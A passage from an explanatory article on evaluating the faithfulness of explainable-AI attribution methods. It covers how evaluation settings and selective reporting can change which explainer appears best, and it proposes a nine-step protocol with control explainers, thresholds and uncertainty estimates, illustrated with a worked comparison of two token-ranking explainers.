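| PneumoniaMNIST, chosen for LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, chosen for Saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, chosen for KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

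On the digits, switching from noise to blurring moves LRP from last place to first. On the X-rays, any of the three explainers can win, depending on the settings. But the wins for Saliency and KernelSHAP are narrow, since the two differ by only about 0.4 points on 500 images, and the paper gives no margin of error. It is safer to conclude that the settings determine whether LRP comes first or last.

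On the other datasets, the choice of settings had less effect on which explainer won. On MNIST, the search found winning settings for LRP and Saliency but not for KernelSHAP. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, Saliency stayed first whichever explainer the search was meant to help, though the settings changed how convincing its win looked. On ImageNet, Saliency led KernelSHAP by 3.8 points under the typical settings but by only 0.45 under the settings chosen for KernelSHAP, which a reader could take for a tie. The search may have missed some winning settings, because it looked for the largest advantage over both rivals together rather than for first place.

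In a separate experiment, Wickstrøm and colleagues chose the best test settings for each explainer separately. LRP's score on the X-rays, where lower is better, improved from 21.31 to 6.06, although its explanations were just as accurate as before. They warn that such scores are not comparable between explainers. Someone who tuned the test for a new explainer but copied the older explainers' scores from earlier papers would see a large but false improvement.

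The points above concern removal tests. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that localisation measures, which check whether the importance falls inside a known region of the image, are harder to manipulate because they have at most one setting. Decisive tokens play the same role in a sentence as a known region does in an image, so measures based on them should share this advantage. But the advantage applies only once someone has chosen a formula. Rank, share and cosine similarity, each with signed or absolute scores, give six versions, and the choice of threshold or rescaling method adds more.

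The study also shows only that manipulation is possible. It contains no evidence that any researcher has searched for favourable settings on purpose.

### How honest researchers can make the same error

Seth and Sankarapu (2025) note in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* that researchers can manipulate an evaluation unintentionally. Suppose a researcher has developed an explainer, believes that it works, and computes several measures, only one of which shows the expected improvement. The researcher may naturally conclude that this measure captures accuracy best and that the others are too crude, and then report only that one. This researcher has chosen the measure because of its result, even without lying.

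Some arithmetic shows how easily this produces a false finding. Suppose that two explainers are equally accurate and that the researcher compares them on ten independent measures, calling a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large at most 5% of the time. The probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Half of all false positives would favour the rival, so the probability of at least one in favour of the new explainer is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. If the researcher runs no significance test and looks for a measure on which the new explainer has the higher average, the probability of finding one is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%.

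Real measures are rarely independent, because they score the same explanations and often use the same information. This lowers the risk of a false positive. If all ten measures always agreed, they would amount to one comparison, and the probability of a false positive would be 5%. If they fell into three independent groups whose members always agreed, the probability would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

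In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues tested for such overlaps by comparing how 14 measures ranked nine image explainers and three dummy methods, such as random scores. Two measures of conciseness had rank correlations between 0.94 and 1.0, and two measures of stability had rank correlations between 0.88 and 1.0. Among pairs of measures of the same type, they classed only these two as potentially redundant, and neither pair measures faithfulness. A researcher who tries several faithfulness measures is therefore making more than one distinct comparison.

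Statisticians have corrections for multiple comparisons, and Stassin and colleagues used one when they tested which measures were correlated. But a correction requires knowing how many comparisons the researcher made, and a reader who sees one measure in a paper can't tell whether the researcher tried only that one or chose it from several because it gave the best result.

A researcher can also innocently make an unjustified choice by copying the measure from an earlier paper. Even if they copy it before seeing their own results, the earlier researcher may have chosen it after seeing theirs, and the new paper would then repeat that selection without any record of it. The copied settings can also be wrong for the new data. Wickstrøm and colleagues give the example of replacing pixels with black, which can work for photographs but may change nothing in an image that already has a black background.

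Researchers can also select examples instead of measures. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) describes showing individual, potentially cherry-picked examples as a common way to evaluate explanations. In a five-token sentence with one decisive token, random scores rank that token first a fifth of the time. Thirty such sentences would give about six correct rankings by chance, enough for a figure with four convincing explanations. The examples in such a figure are real, but the reader needs to know how many others the researcher looked at.

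The choice of comparison can have the same effect. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) says that most studies in the field survey users to compare a new explanation with no explanation. It argues that almost any explanation, correct or not, will increase users' satisfaction, so the new method is likely to score higher whatever its quality.

### How often researchers measure accuracy

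Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major computer science conferences. In 33% of these papers, the only evidence was anecdotal, meaning individual examples that look right. Of all 312 papers, 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study.

Even the papers with a quantitative evaluation didn't necessarily measure accuracy. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of a good explanation, and most of these papers evaluated only one or two. In 73 papers it was exactly one, often plausibility, which is agreement with what people already believe. Practice did improve over the period, as quantitative evaluation became slightly more common and fewer papers relied on examples alone.

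*Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research needs firmer foundations, gives a newer count. A language model classified papers from three leading machine learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. On average, 56% of the explainability papers claimed to test faithfulness experimentally, ranging from 49% to 63% across conferences. The 56% figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 58%, which included quantitative evaluation of any property. The 56% figure also counts claims, so it would still include a paper with a badly chosen test.

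The picture is worse where people apply explainers to practical problems:

| Field | Studies reviewed | Main way of judging explanations | Studies that used quantitative measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting network intrusions | 129 | Authors' own inspection (117) | 5 |
| Dental imaging | 61 | Qualitative assessment (27) | 8 |
| Cancer imaging | 193 | Feedback from experts (104) | 10 |

The figures on intrusions come from *Performance Analysis of Explainable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT Networks*, those on teeth from *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, and those on cancer from *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*. If anything, the last column overstates how well the explanations were tested. None of the eight dental studies ran what the dental review defines as a formal test of faithfulness, and the measures in the cancer studies mostly assessed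 the model's predictions instead of its explanations.

Tests with people are even rarer in the wider literature. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers by keyword and found 128 (0.7%) with a human study. This share is probably lower than the 22% in Nauta and colleagues' review because a keyword search also picks up papers that only mention explainability.

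These counts include all researchers who measured something, whether or not they gave a reason for their choice of measure. Only papers that used a measure could justify one, so at most 58% of the papers in the 2014–2020 sample did.

### Is convention reason enough?

Researchers have some reason to use a measure just because it is standard. A shared measure makes results comparable between papers, and a researcher who commits to it in advance can't pick a more flattering one later.

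Citing earlier uses of a measure would justify it better if the field had a standard, but Dembinsky and colleagues report no consensus on which measures are appropriate. Wickstrøm and colleagues' 18 combinations all used options that were common in the literature, so a researcher could have followed convention and still ranked any of the three explainers first on the X-rays. Citing earlier uses would justify each of these conflicting results equally well.

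Even if a measure really is standard, that only justifies using it for comparison with earlier work. The measure may not suit the new data or the purpose of the explanation.

### Does reporting every measure remove the choice?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends evaluating an explainer on several diverse measures and reporting where they disagree. Nauta and colleagues similarly advise covering as many of their twelve properties as possible. This is good advice because using several measures exposes results that depend on only one and makes selective reporting harder.

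However, nobody can report every measure. There are 41 groups, many with several formulas, and some formulas have 18 or more settings, so somebody has to choose a shorter list. That list can favour one explanation over another. In the earlier comparison, explanations B and C each do better on three of the nine measures in the table and tie on the other three. If the evaluator lists average precision separately from reciprocal rank, C leads by four to three, even though the two measures always give the same number when there is only one decisive token.

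A long table also leaves the reader to decide which measure matters. A hospital or a bank can usually deploy only one explainer, so it has to make that decision if the measures disagree. The researcher who ran the tests can often explain what each measure captures better than a reader who sees only the scores. Reporting every measure is therefore useful alongside a justification but can't replace it.

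### Does averaging over settings solve the problem?

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose a remedy called Mean Resilience Rank. For each combination of settings, the evaluator ranks the M explainers from 0 (best) to M − 1 (worst) and divides each rank by M. An explainer's final score is the average of these values over all admitted combinations. With three explainers, the score ranges from 0 for an explainer that always ranks best to 0.67 for one that always ranks worst.

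Over all four datasets, LRP ranked first with 0.29, followed by KernelSHAP with 0.31 and Saliency with 0.41. Saliency had the worst average on every dataset, although under the typical settings it had ranked first on three of the four, and LRP had ranked last on those three. On these figures, the method reverses the conclusion that most readers would have drawn from a single conventional test.

The figures should be treated with caution because some of them are inconsistent. On FashionMNIST, LRP's average of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0 would put it second under every combination, but the scores reported for one of those combinations (31.83 for Saliency, 37.36 for KernelSHAP and 43.80 for LRP) put it third. On PneumoniaMNIST, the three averages should add up to 1 but come to 0.91.

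Even with correct figures, the result would depend on which settings the evaluator admits, as Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge. The two MNIST tests in the earlier table make this easy to see. With noise, the order is Saliency, KernelSHAP, LRP. With blurring, it is LRP, Saliency, KernelSHAP. Suppose that the evaluator also admits stronger kinds of blurring and that these give the same order as the first:

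| Settings admitted | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and one kind of blurring | 0.33 | **0.17** | 0.50 |
| Noise and two kinds of blurring | **0.22** | **0.22** | 0.56 |
| Noise and three kinds of blurring | **0.17** | 0.25 | 0.58 |

Adding near-copies of one setting changes the winner from Saliency to LRP. The average treats every admitted setting as equally good evidence, just as counting completions treats every way of filling in the labels as equally likely.

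The result also depends on which explainers are compared. If we drop KernelSHAP, which never won, from the first row, LRP and Saliency tie with one win each, and Saliency no longer leads. The average also counts a lead of 0.4 points as much as a lead of 6.

Wickstrøm and colleagues base their method on the idea that a good explainer should do well under all settings. This is reasonable when the settings are arbitrary variants of one test, such as replacing 14 or 28 pixels at a time. It is less reasonable when some settings make the images so strange that the model's output no longer means much, because we can't expect even a good explainer to do well there. It also doesn't work for measures of different things. If an explainer's position by rank is averaged with its position by share, a user can't tell from the result whether the decisive word comes first or how much importance it gets.

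The method is useful because it makes it harder to hide the choice of a favourable setting, but the evaluator now has to justify the list of settings instead of a single one. It also takes a lot of computation, since every explainer has to be tested with every combination of settings.

### What happens when the wrong explainer reaches an audit

An auditor checking whether a lender's model relies on race may choose an explainer because it scored well in a published evaluation. If that evaluation used a bad measure, the auditor may clear a model that discriminates. For example, the removal test PGU failed in seven of Rawal and colleagues' ten cases in which a model relied on a protected attribute.

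Measures based on a few known features can also mislead an auditor. As the example of obvious and subtle tokens showed, labels that cover only the obvious ones can favour an explainer that misses more of the subtle ones. A feature that stands in for race, such as a postcode, is more likely to be subtle than obvious.

An explainer could also make the opposite mistake and report that a lender's model used a protected attribute when it didn't, which could lead an auditor to accuse the lender wrongly. Shanklin and colleagues describe similar harm in other settings. A doctor may trust a diagnosis because the explanation points to medically relevant evidence that the model didn't use, and a developer may spend time removing the wrong feature while the real source of an error remains.

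Shanklin and colleagues study one legal case in detail. A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule, Regulation B, requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew guidance that had explicitly applied this duty to complex algorithms, but they note that the underlying requirement didn't change.

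Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a Shapley method, which splits a joint effect among the factors that cause it. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently of everything else:

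| Factor | Shapley share | Reduction if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries if the lender ranked factors by their Shapley share. It would name the short history and the high use of credit if the lender ranked them by the effect of correcting each one. The two notices share no reasons, though each describes the same model correctly by its own definition of importance. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, nothing in the first notice would lead the applicant to check it.

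The second ranking, which corrects one factor at a time, isn't always better. It gives no credit to either of two factors when each is enough for a penalty on its own. The notice is meant partly to help applicants find errors and improve their chances. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that this purpose counts against the Shapley ranking here but doesn't supply a rule to replace it. An evaluator who adopted either ranking without comment would have made that decision for the applicant.

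The risk is greater when the organisation under audit chooses the measure. A lender that prefers harmless-looking reasons could try several explainers, find a measure on which the one giving those reasons scores best, and present the score as independent support. Every number in its report could be correct, but a regulator who receives only the winning score can't tell whether the lender chose the measure because it was suitable or because it gave the preferred result. Seth and Sankarapu argue that unreliable measures will also make it hard to establish compliance with the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 13 sets transparency requirements for high-risk systems.

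## A systematic protocol for choosing, checking and reporting a measure

Amara and colleagues asked for a systematic way to evaluate accuracy when only part of the ground truth is known, but didn't propose one. Some of the nine steps below come from published guidance, and others respond to problems in the studies described so far.

1. State the decision that the evaluation will inform.
2. Record the tokens known to matter, the source of that knowledge, and the unlabelled tokens.
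3. Confirm that the model used the known tokens.
4. Choose a primary measure by asking what it must ignore and what it must detect, before seeing any results.
5. Run control explainers, which are explainers of known quality.
6. Set thresholds from the controls' scores.
7. Repeat the comparison with other admissible measures and other completions.
8. Estimate how much the result could change with a different sample of examples.
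9. Publish all settings, labels and scores.

To illustrate the steps, suppose a company's language model sometimes mishandles negation. Its developers want a tool that ranks a prompt's tokens by importance, and they will read each ranking from the top until they find a word that explains the output. They have to choose between two explainers, P and Q.

### What to settle before running the explainers

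The decision comes first because it determines which errors matter. These developers will see only the order of the tokens. It matters to them whether the negation ranks first or fourth, but hardly matters whether it ranks eighth or tenth. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, likewise argue that the setting in which people will use an explanation should determine how researchers evaluate it.

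The developers have 200 prompts of ten tokens, each with one negation. In their spreadsheet, they mark each negation with a 1 and leave the other 1,800 tokens blank rather than entering zeros. Beside each 1, they write why they expected the negation to matter, so that a reader can see whether the labels cover only obvious words.

They began with 260 prompts and applied the replacement check to each negation. In 60 prompts the model's probabilities hardly changed, so they dropped these and reported the number. But the developers are looking for cases where the model ignores a negation, and the dropped prompts may contain most of them. The study can't show how accurate P and Q are on the dropped prompts.

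Next comes the measure. Asking what it must ignore and what it must detect usually leaves few candidates:

| What people will do with the scores | The measure must ignore | The measure must detect | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a list of tokens from the top | The sizes of the scores | The decisive token falling out of the first places | Reciprocal rank |
| Look at a heatmap | The scale of the scores | The decisive token losing weight to other tokens | Share of the total score |
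| Inspect a fixed number of top tokens | The order among those tokens | A decisive token missing from them | Recall in the top k |

The developers' tool matches the first row. Before running P or Q on the 200 prompts, they write down and date this justification:

> Developers will read the tokens in order of importance and will not see the scores, so our primary measure is the mean reciprocal rank of the negation, with tokens ranked by signed score and ties broken at random. It does not depend on the scale of the scores, and it falls more when the negation drops from first to second than from fourth to fifth. It also falls when an explainer ranks any other word above the negation, even if that word mattered more, so we will repeat the comparison with each prompt's topic word counted as decisive too. P takes three times as long to run as Q, so a lead of less than 0.05 would not justify using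 P.

In this text, the developers acknowledge a known bias of the measure and commit to testing it. They also set the smallest difference that would affect their choice. None of this depends on which explainer performs best.

### Control explainers and the thresholds they give

We can test a measure by using it to score an explainer whose quality we already know. Quantus' *User guidelines*, which accompany a software library of evaluation measures, advise including a random explanation for this purpose. If one token in ten is decisive, a random explanation has an expected reciprocal rank of 0.29.

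Random numbers can be a poor control for measures that use the size of the scores, as Yin and Neubig's all-positive baseline showed. A better control shuffles each explainer's scores among the tokens of a sentence, because this keeps the spread and the number of negative scores the same and changes only which token gets which score.

A second control always ranks the last token first and puts the rest in random order. It never consults the model, yet it would get full marks on "After dinner they are not", where "not" is the last token. Suppose that the negation comes last in 73 of the 200 prompts. In the others, its expected reciprocal rank is the average of 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, which is 0.214. The control therefore scores

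(73 × 1 + 127 × 0.214) / 200 = 0.50

An explainer with a score of 0.50 may look far better than chance and still have found nothing except the end of the prompt.

A rule that searches for words such as "not" and "never" would score even higher, at 1. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) acknowledge in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* that their own measures have a similar weakness, since an explainer that highlights a single pixel could get a perfect score.

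Running the explainer on a copy of the model with random weights can expose such a rule. This test is due to Adebayo and colleagues. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it, an explanation that barely changes when the weights become random isn't explaining the model. An explanation method called guided backpropagation failed the test. The word-search rule would still score 1 on the randomised copy, whereas the score of an explainer that depends on what the model learned should fall towards one of the two controls above.

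The last kind of control is an explainer built to give the correct answer. The simplest version looks up the labelled token in the spreadsheet and ranks it first. It must score 1. If it doesn't, the software contains an error, such as matching scores to the wrong tokens when the tokenizer splits a word in two.

A more informative version takes the exact contributions from a model that people can read, such as a logistic regression. The evaluator hides every label except the one for the negation and scores the exact explanation as if it came from an ordinary explainer. Suppose the explanation ranks the negation first in 150 prompts, second in 40 and fourth in 10. Its mean reciprocal rank is (150 + 20 + 2.5)/200 = 0.86. Because the explanation is exact, the 0.14 shortfall from a perfect score of 1 is due entirely to the hidden labels.

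| Control | Mean reciprocal rank | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.29 | Chance level |
| Last token first | 0.50 | Whether position alone earns a high score |
| P on a model with random weights | 0.31 | Whether P depends on what the model learned |
| Labels copied from the spreadsheet | 1.00 | Errors in the software |
| Exact explanation of a readable model | 0.86 | The effect of missing labels |

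0.86 is only a rough guide to the highest score P or Q could deserve, because a language model may rely on negations more or less than the logistic regression does. But it is a reason not to treat 1 as the target. An explainer could score above 0.86 just by favouring obvious words.

Controls can also supply the threshold that Amara and colleagues left open. In a threshold test on n tokens, a random explanation passes with probability (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻¹, where τ is the smallest share of the total score that passes. To let random explanations through only 5% of the time, we set this equal to 0.05 and solve for τ:

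τ = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n−1))

This gives 0.53 for five tokens, 0.28 for ten and 0.15 for twenty. On the dinner sentence, explanation B gives "not" a share of 0.40 and would fail, even though that is twice an equal share. A random explanation can easily give one word a large share in a sentence this short.

The position control is a harder baseline to beat than random scores. If it gives its whole score to the last token, it passes on all 73 prompts that end in the negation, for a pass rate of 36.5%. An explainer with a pass rate of 30% would do much better than random scores, which pass 5% of the time, but worse than a rule that ignores the model.

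### Testing a measure without ground truth

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, developed a test of measures called MetaQuantus that needs no labels at all. They point out that nobody can check whether a measure is valid, meaning that it measures what it should, without knowing the correct explanations. But one can check whether it is reliable. The test works like this:

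1. Score several explainers on a set of images.
2. Make a change so small that the model still predicts the same class, and score the explainers again. The change is either slight noise in the image or a tiny random adjustment of the model's weights.
3. Make a change so large that the predicted class differs, and score them once more.
4. Repeat the changes several times and average the results.

After a small change, a good measure should give similar scores and rank the explainers in the same order. After a large one, the scores should be clearly different and worse. MetaQuantus combines these expectations in one number:

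reliability = (p_small + (1 − p_large) + same rank + worse score) / 4

Here p_small and p_large are average p-values from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the scores before and after a change. A high p-value means there is little evidence of a difference. "Same rank" is the share of cases in which an explainer keeps its rank after a small change, and "worse score" is the share in which its score gets worse after a large one.

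Hedström and colleagues tested ten measures, two from each of five categories. On ImageNet photographs, a removal test called Pixel-Flipping had a reliability of 0.70, and another faithfulness measure, Faithfulness Correlation, had 0.48. After barely visible changes, the three explainers kept their ranks about 71% of the time under Pixel-Flipping and about 34% of the time under Faithfulness Correlation. Explainers ranked at random would keep their ranks a third of the time, so the Faithfulness Correlation ranking after a change was close to random. A researcher would have good reason to avoid that measure, at least with those settings.

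The combined number is harder to interpret than its parts. If a small change has no systematic effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so even a well-behaved measure will often average only about 0.5 on that part. And if a measure shifts every score by the same tiny amount, the p-value can be close to zero even though the shift has no practical importance. This may have happened to a measure of explanation complexity, which kept the explainers in exactly the same order after every small change but had average p-values of only 0.17 and 0.22.

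Reliability also doesn't imply validity, as Hedström and colleagues warn. Suppose a measure ignores the explanation and returns the model's confidence in its original prediction. Small changes would hardly affect it, and all explainers would stay tied. Large changes would lower it. It should therefore do very well on MetaQuantus, although it contains no information about explanations. The control built to be right would reveal this flaw, because the measure would score it no higher than a random explanation. A few known tokens are enough for this test of validity, which isn't possible without any.

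The results most relevant to decisive tokens are those for measures that use a known region of the image. One such measure, the Pointing-Game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the region. After large changes, its scores got worse in only 20% of cases in one test and 3% in the other. Hedström and colleagues suspect that the regions were so large that even a bad explanation could hit them. The measure also gives each image only a pass or a fail, so an explanation that failed before the change can't score worse after it. In text, checking whether the decisive token ranks first has the same limitation, and reciprocal rank has it to a lesser degree.

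The experiments covered only image classifiers. For text, the small change could be a substitution that doesn't change the model's prediction, but evaluators would have to make sure it doesn't change which words matter.

Fresz and colleagues borrowed a different test from psychology, following a proposal by Tomsett and colleagues. They joined four images into a mosaic, two of which belonged to the class that the explainer had to explain, and measured how much of the importance fell on the correct two. Each mosaic produces a ranking of the explainers. They treated the mosaics as raters and computed how well the raters agreed:

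α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A value of 1 means that every mosaic ranks the explainers identically, and 0 means that the rankings are no more alike than random ones. On ImageNet, the measures had values between 0.49 and 0.85.

They also built an easy case, with mosaics of cats and sports cars, and a hard one, with mosaics of two similar-looking breeds of mountain dog. Precision (the share of positive importance that fell on the correct images) was much lower on the dogs, as they had predicted. Such pairs are controls for the whole procedure, because a measure that gave both cases the same score would miss an obvious difference.

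High agreement is reassuring only if the measure has no consistent bias. A dot product that favours explainers with all-positive scores could produce the same wrong ranking on every sentence, and α would be close to 1. Low agreement can occur even when the measure is sound, because different explainers may suit different inputs. The value of α is most useful for judging whether the average ranking will hold for the next input.

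### The result for P and Q

After these checks, the developers run both explainers on the 200 prompts. The table groups the prompts by where each explainer ranked the negation:

| Prompts | Rank under P | Rank under Q |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 34 | 1 | 4 |
| 17 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 1 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 52 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 |

The mean reciprocal rank is 0.71 for P and 0.64 for Q. Since both explained the same prompts, the developers compute the difference for each prompt and then average. The mean difference is 0.07 and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.424, so

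standard error = 0.424 / √200 = 0.03

95% interval = 0.07 ± 1.96 × 0.03 = 0.01 to 0.13

The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain P's lead. But the interval includes values below 0.05, the smallest lead that would justify P's longer running time, so the study is too small to establish that the lead is large enough. If the estimate and the spread stayed the same, the study would need about 1,730 prompts to raise the lower end of the interval to 0.05.

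This calculation treats the prompts as independent. If the developers had written 20 templates and produced ten prompts from each, an explainer that failed on one prompt would probably fail on the other nine from the same template, and the true uncertainty would be larger than calculated. They should then compute one average difference per template and base the standard error on those 20 numbers.

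Other measures may rank the methods differently. Suppose Q gives the negation a larger average share of the total score, 0.31 against 0.27. This doesn't affect the choice for a tool that shows only the order of the tokens, but the developers should still publish the result, because another team may want to display a heatmap.

The missing labels raise a more serious problem. Suppose that Q ranked the topic word first, as explanation B did with "dinner", in the 51 prompts where only P ranked the negation first. Suppose also that P ranked the topic word first in 10 of the 18 prompts where it ranked the negation fourth and Q ranked the negation first, and that both explainers ranked the topic word below the negation in all other prompts.

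If the topic words mattered, these first-place rankings were correct. Q then gains 0.75 in 34 prompts and 0.5 in 17, which raises its average to 0.81. P gains 0.75 in 10 prompts, which raises its average to only 0.75. Q now leads by 0.06, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.09.

The developers could report this conclusion:

> P ranked the negation higher than Q did on average (0.71 against 0.64; difference 0.07, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.13). We can't conclude that P is more accurate overall, because Q scores higher (0.81 against 0.75) if the topic words also influenced the model. We have not yet tested whether they did.

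P's lead in finding negations doesn't depend on the topic words, because the position of the negation is the same whatever else mattered. A team that only wants to see negations early can rely on that lead. But these developers want to find whichever word explains the output, so the order is unsettled for them.

They can make progress by checking just 61 topic words, which is far less work than labelling the remaining 1,800 tokens. In each of these 61 prompts, one of the explainers ranked the topic word above the negation, and only these words' labels can change the comparison. If replacing the topic word shows that it mattered in more than about 53% of the 61 prompts, with those cases spread evenly among the groups, Q moves ahead.

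### What is good enough?

Comparing P and Q can't show whether either is worth using. The lowest standard is beating chance, and both explainers score far above the chance level of 0.29. But this establishes very little, since the rule that ranks the last token first also beats chance.

A simple alternative method is a better standard. P scores 0.21 higher than that rule, and Q scores 0.14 higher. If the standard error of each difference is 0.04, the intervals are 0.13 to 0.29 for P and 0.06 to 0.22 for Q, so both beat the rule. But the rule already achieves 60% of Q's improvement over chance, so Q is less impressive than its raw score of 0.64 suggests. In practice, the alternative should be whatever people would otherwise use, such as a cheaper explainer or the keyword search.

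The highest standard is whether greater accuracy helps the people who read the explanations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 participants. They generated curves of 200 points that wandered at random, and added a peak or a valley to a 30-point stretch of each curve. A simulated AI labelled a curve A if it contained the peak and B if it contained the valley. A heatmap marked the stretch that determined the label, but didn't show whether it was a peak or a valley.

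Each participant saw heatmaps at only one level of accuracy. In one group, the heatmap covered the correct stretch completely. In the others, the researchers shifted it so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the correct stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

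| Overlap with the correct stretch | Correct predictions | Difference from full overlap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 points (−14.8 to 1.7) |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 points (−22.2 to −7.0) |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 points (−24.0 to −9.0) |

Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues decided that a 10-percentage-point loss in accuracy, or two more errors in 20 predictions, would be meaningful. For each comparison, they tested whether there was a loss and whether they could rule out one that large. Reducing overlap from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, because predictions were already close to guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because they could neither detect a loss nor rule out one of 10 points.

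Equal improvements in accuracy therefore aren't necessarily equally useful. Raising an explainer's accuracy from 55% to 70% would have barely helped these participants. Even among the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, only 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern that the AI used.

The study doesn't provide a threshold for other evaluations. A heatmap's overlap with a stretch of a curve isn't comparable to a mean reciprocal rank, and people reading text can draw on their own knowledge. Every group also received some explanation, so we can't tell whether a heatmap with 55% overlap was useless or worse than no explanation.

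Its method does transfer. The company could plant faults in the model, give some developers lists from P and others lists from Q, and count how many faults each group finds. It should use this count rather than ask developers whether the lists were helpful, because in the experiment, 40% of the people with 70% overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they predicted little better than chance.

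### How existing guidance covers the steps

| Step | Closest published guidance |
|---|---|
| State the decision | Sokol and Vogt |
| Record known and unlabelled tokens | Amara and colleagues, who describe the problem |
| Confirm that the model used them | Bastings and colleagues, for planted cues |
| Choose and justify the measure in advance | Amara and colleagues for the justification, Baer and colleagues for fixing the analysis beforehand |
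| Run controls | Quantus for random explanations, Fresz and colleagues for easy and hard cases |
| Set thresholds from the controls | None of these sources |
| Try other measures and completions | *Local Additive Feature Attribution* for measures, Arras and colleagues for nested references |
| Report uncertainty | Baer and colleagues, including a margin fixed in advance |
| Publish the settings | *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and Quantus |

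The synthesis also includes the control that ranks the last token first, the exact explanation of a readable model, and the questions about what a measure must ignore and what it must detect.

The guidelines for Quantus, the most practical of these sources, single out three settings that often change results: how a test alters the input, whether it normalises the scores, and whether it uses their signs. They also warn that Quantus's version of a measure may differ from the original, because papers often omit code, settings or even the formula. A report should therefore name the software and its version as well as the measure.

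An explanation can accurately describe a bad model, and someone looking for the cause of the model's errors needs such an explanation. The guidelines advise users to make sure that the model is well trained, since a badly behaved model "will have useless explanations". This advice is sound when the reference comes from the data, but confirming that the model used the known tokens is a more direct safeguard than requiring a good model.

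*Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers a ten-item checklist for reporting explanations. It is mainly about the assumptions behind the explainer, such as what it treats as the absence of a feature and what it compares the input with. An example from the same survey shows why these belong in a report. Take a model with one feature and the output

f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x)

At x = 1 the gradient is 0.034, so a gradient explainer would score the feature as almost irrelevant. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, gives 0.993 with a baseline of 0 but only 0.075 with a baseline of 0.5. If a study reported "Integrated Gradients" without the baseline, readers could not reproduce its scores, even if the accuracy measure had been chosen carefully.

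The framework by Dembinsky and colleagues sorts measures by the quality they assess (such as fidelity, plausibility or continuity), the type of explanation they apply to, and how far the evaluation depends on its context. A researcher can use it first to discard measures of the wrong kind. It doesn't separate reciprocal rank from share of the total score, because both compare the same type of explanation with the same labels. Choosing between those two requires knowing what people will do with the scores.

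Sokol and Vogt propose evaluating the parts of an explanation system separately, then in groups, and finally as a whole. For P and Q, this would let the company test the design of the list with any accurate explainer, apart from the accuracy of the scores. It would also distinguish two commonly confused reasons why developers might fail to find a fault: the explanation was inaccurate, or it was accurate but in a confusing format. Baer and colleagues' experiment illustrates the second, as 23 participants across the four groups described only the coloured areas and no feature of the curve beneath them.

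### Cost, early commitment and different uses

Choosing between two explainers with this protocol takes nine steps, but most need little work or compute. The random and last-token controls need no runs of the model, and the replacement check needs one extra run per prompt, whereas an explainer such as SHAP needs many runs for every explanation. Retraining, wider labelling and studies with people take much more. No step requires retraining, and the protocol limits labelling to the tokens that could change the result.

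User studies vary in cost. Baer and colleagues paid each participant £3, or £600 in total, before any fees or staff time. Testing busy specialists on real work would cost far more. Sokol and Vogt suggest sharing this burden by building a library of components that researchers have already tested in clearly described settings. A team could then reuse a tested list or heatmap and evaluate only its new explainer. A team that can't afford a user study can still do the other steps, provided it doesn't claim to have shown that its explanations help anyone.

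A researcher who chooses a measure in advance can avoid being stuck with a bad one by first trying it on a separate set of, say, 40 prompts, using only the controls. If the last-token rule scores higher than the exact explanation of a readable model, the researcher can still change the measure freely, because nobody yet knows how it affects P and Q.

Some faults will appear only after the developers see the results. If they find that their program ranked tokens by absolute value, contrary to the plan, they should correct it and publish both sets of results with the reason for the change. Changing the measure needs more caution than fixing a program error. The developers can test their reason for a change by asking whether it would have persuaded them if the change had helped the other explainer. Researchers who commit to a plan in advance can still run other analyses later, but they need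 to tell readers which ones they planned.

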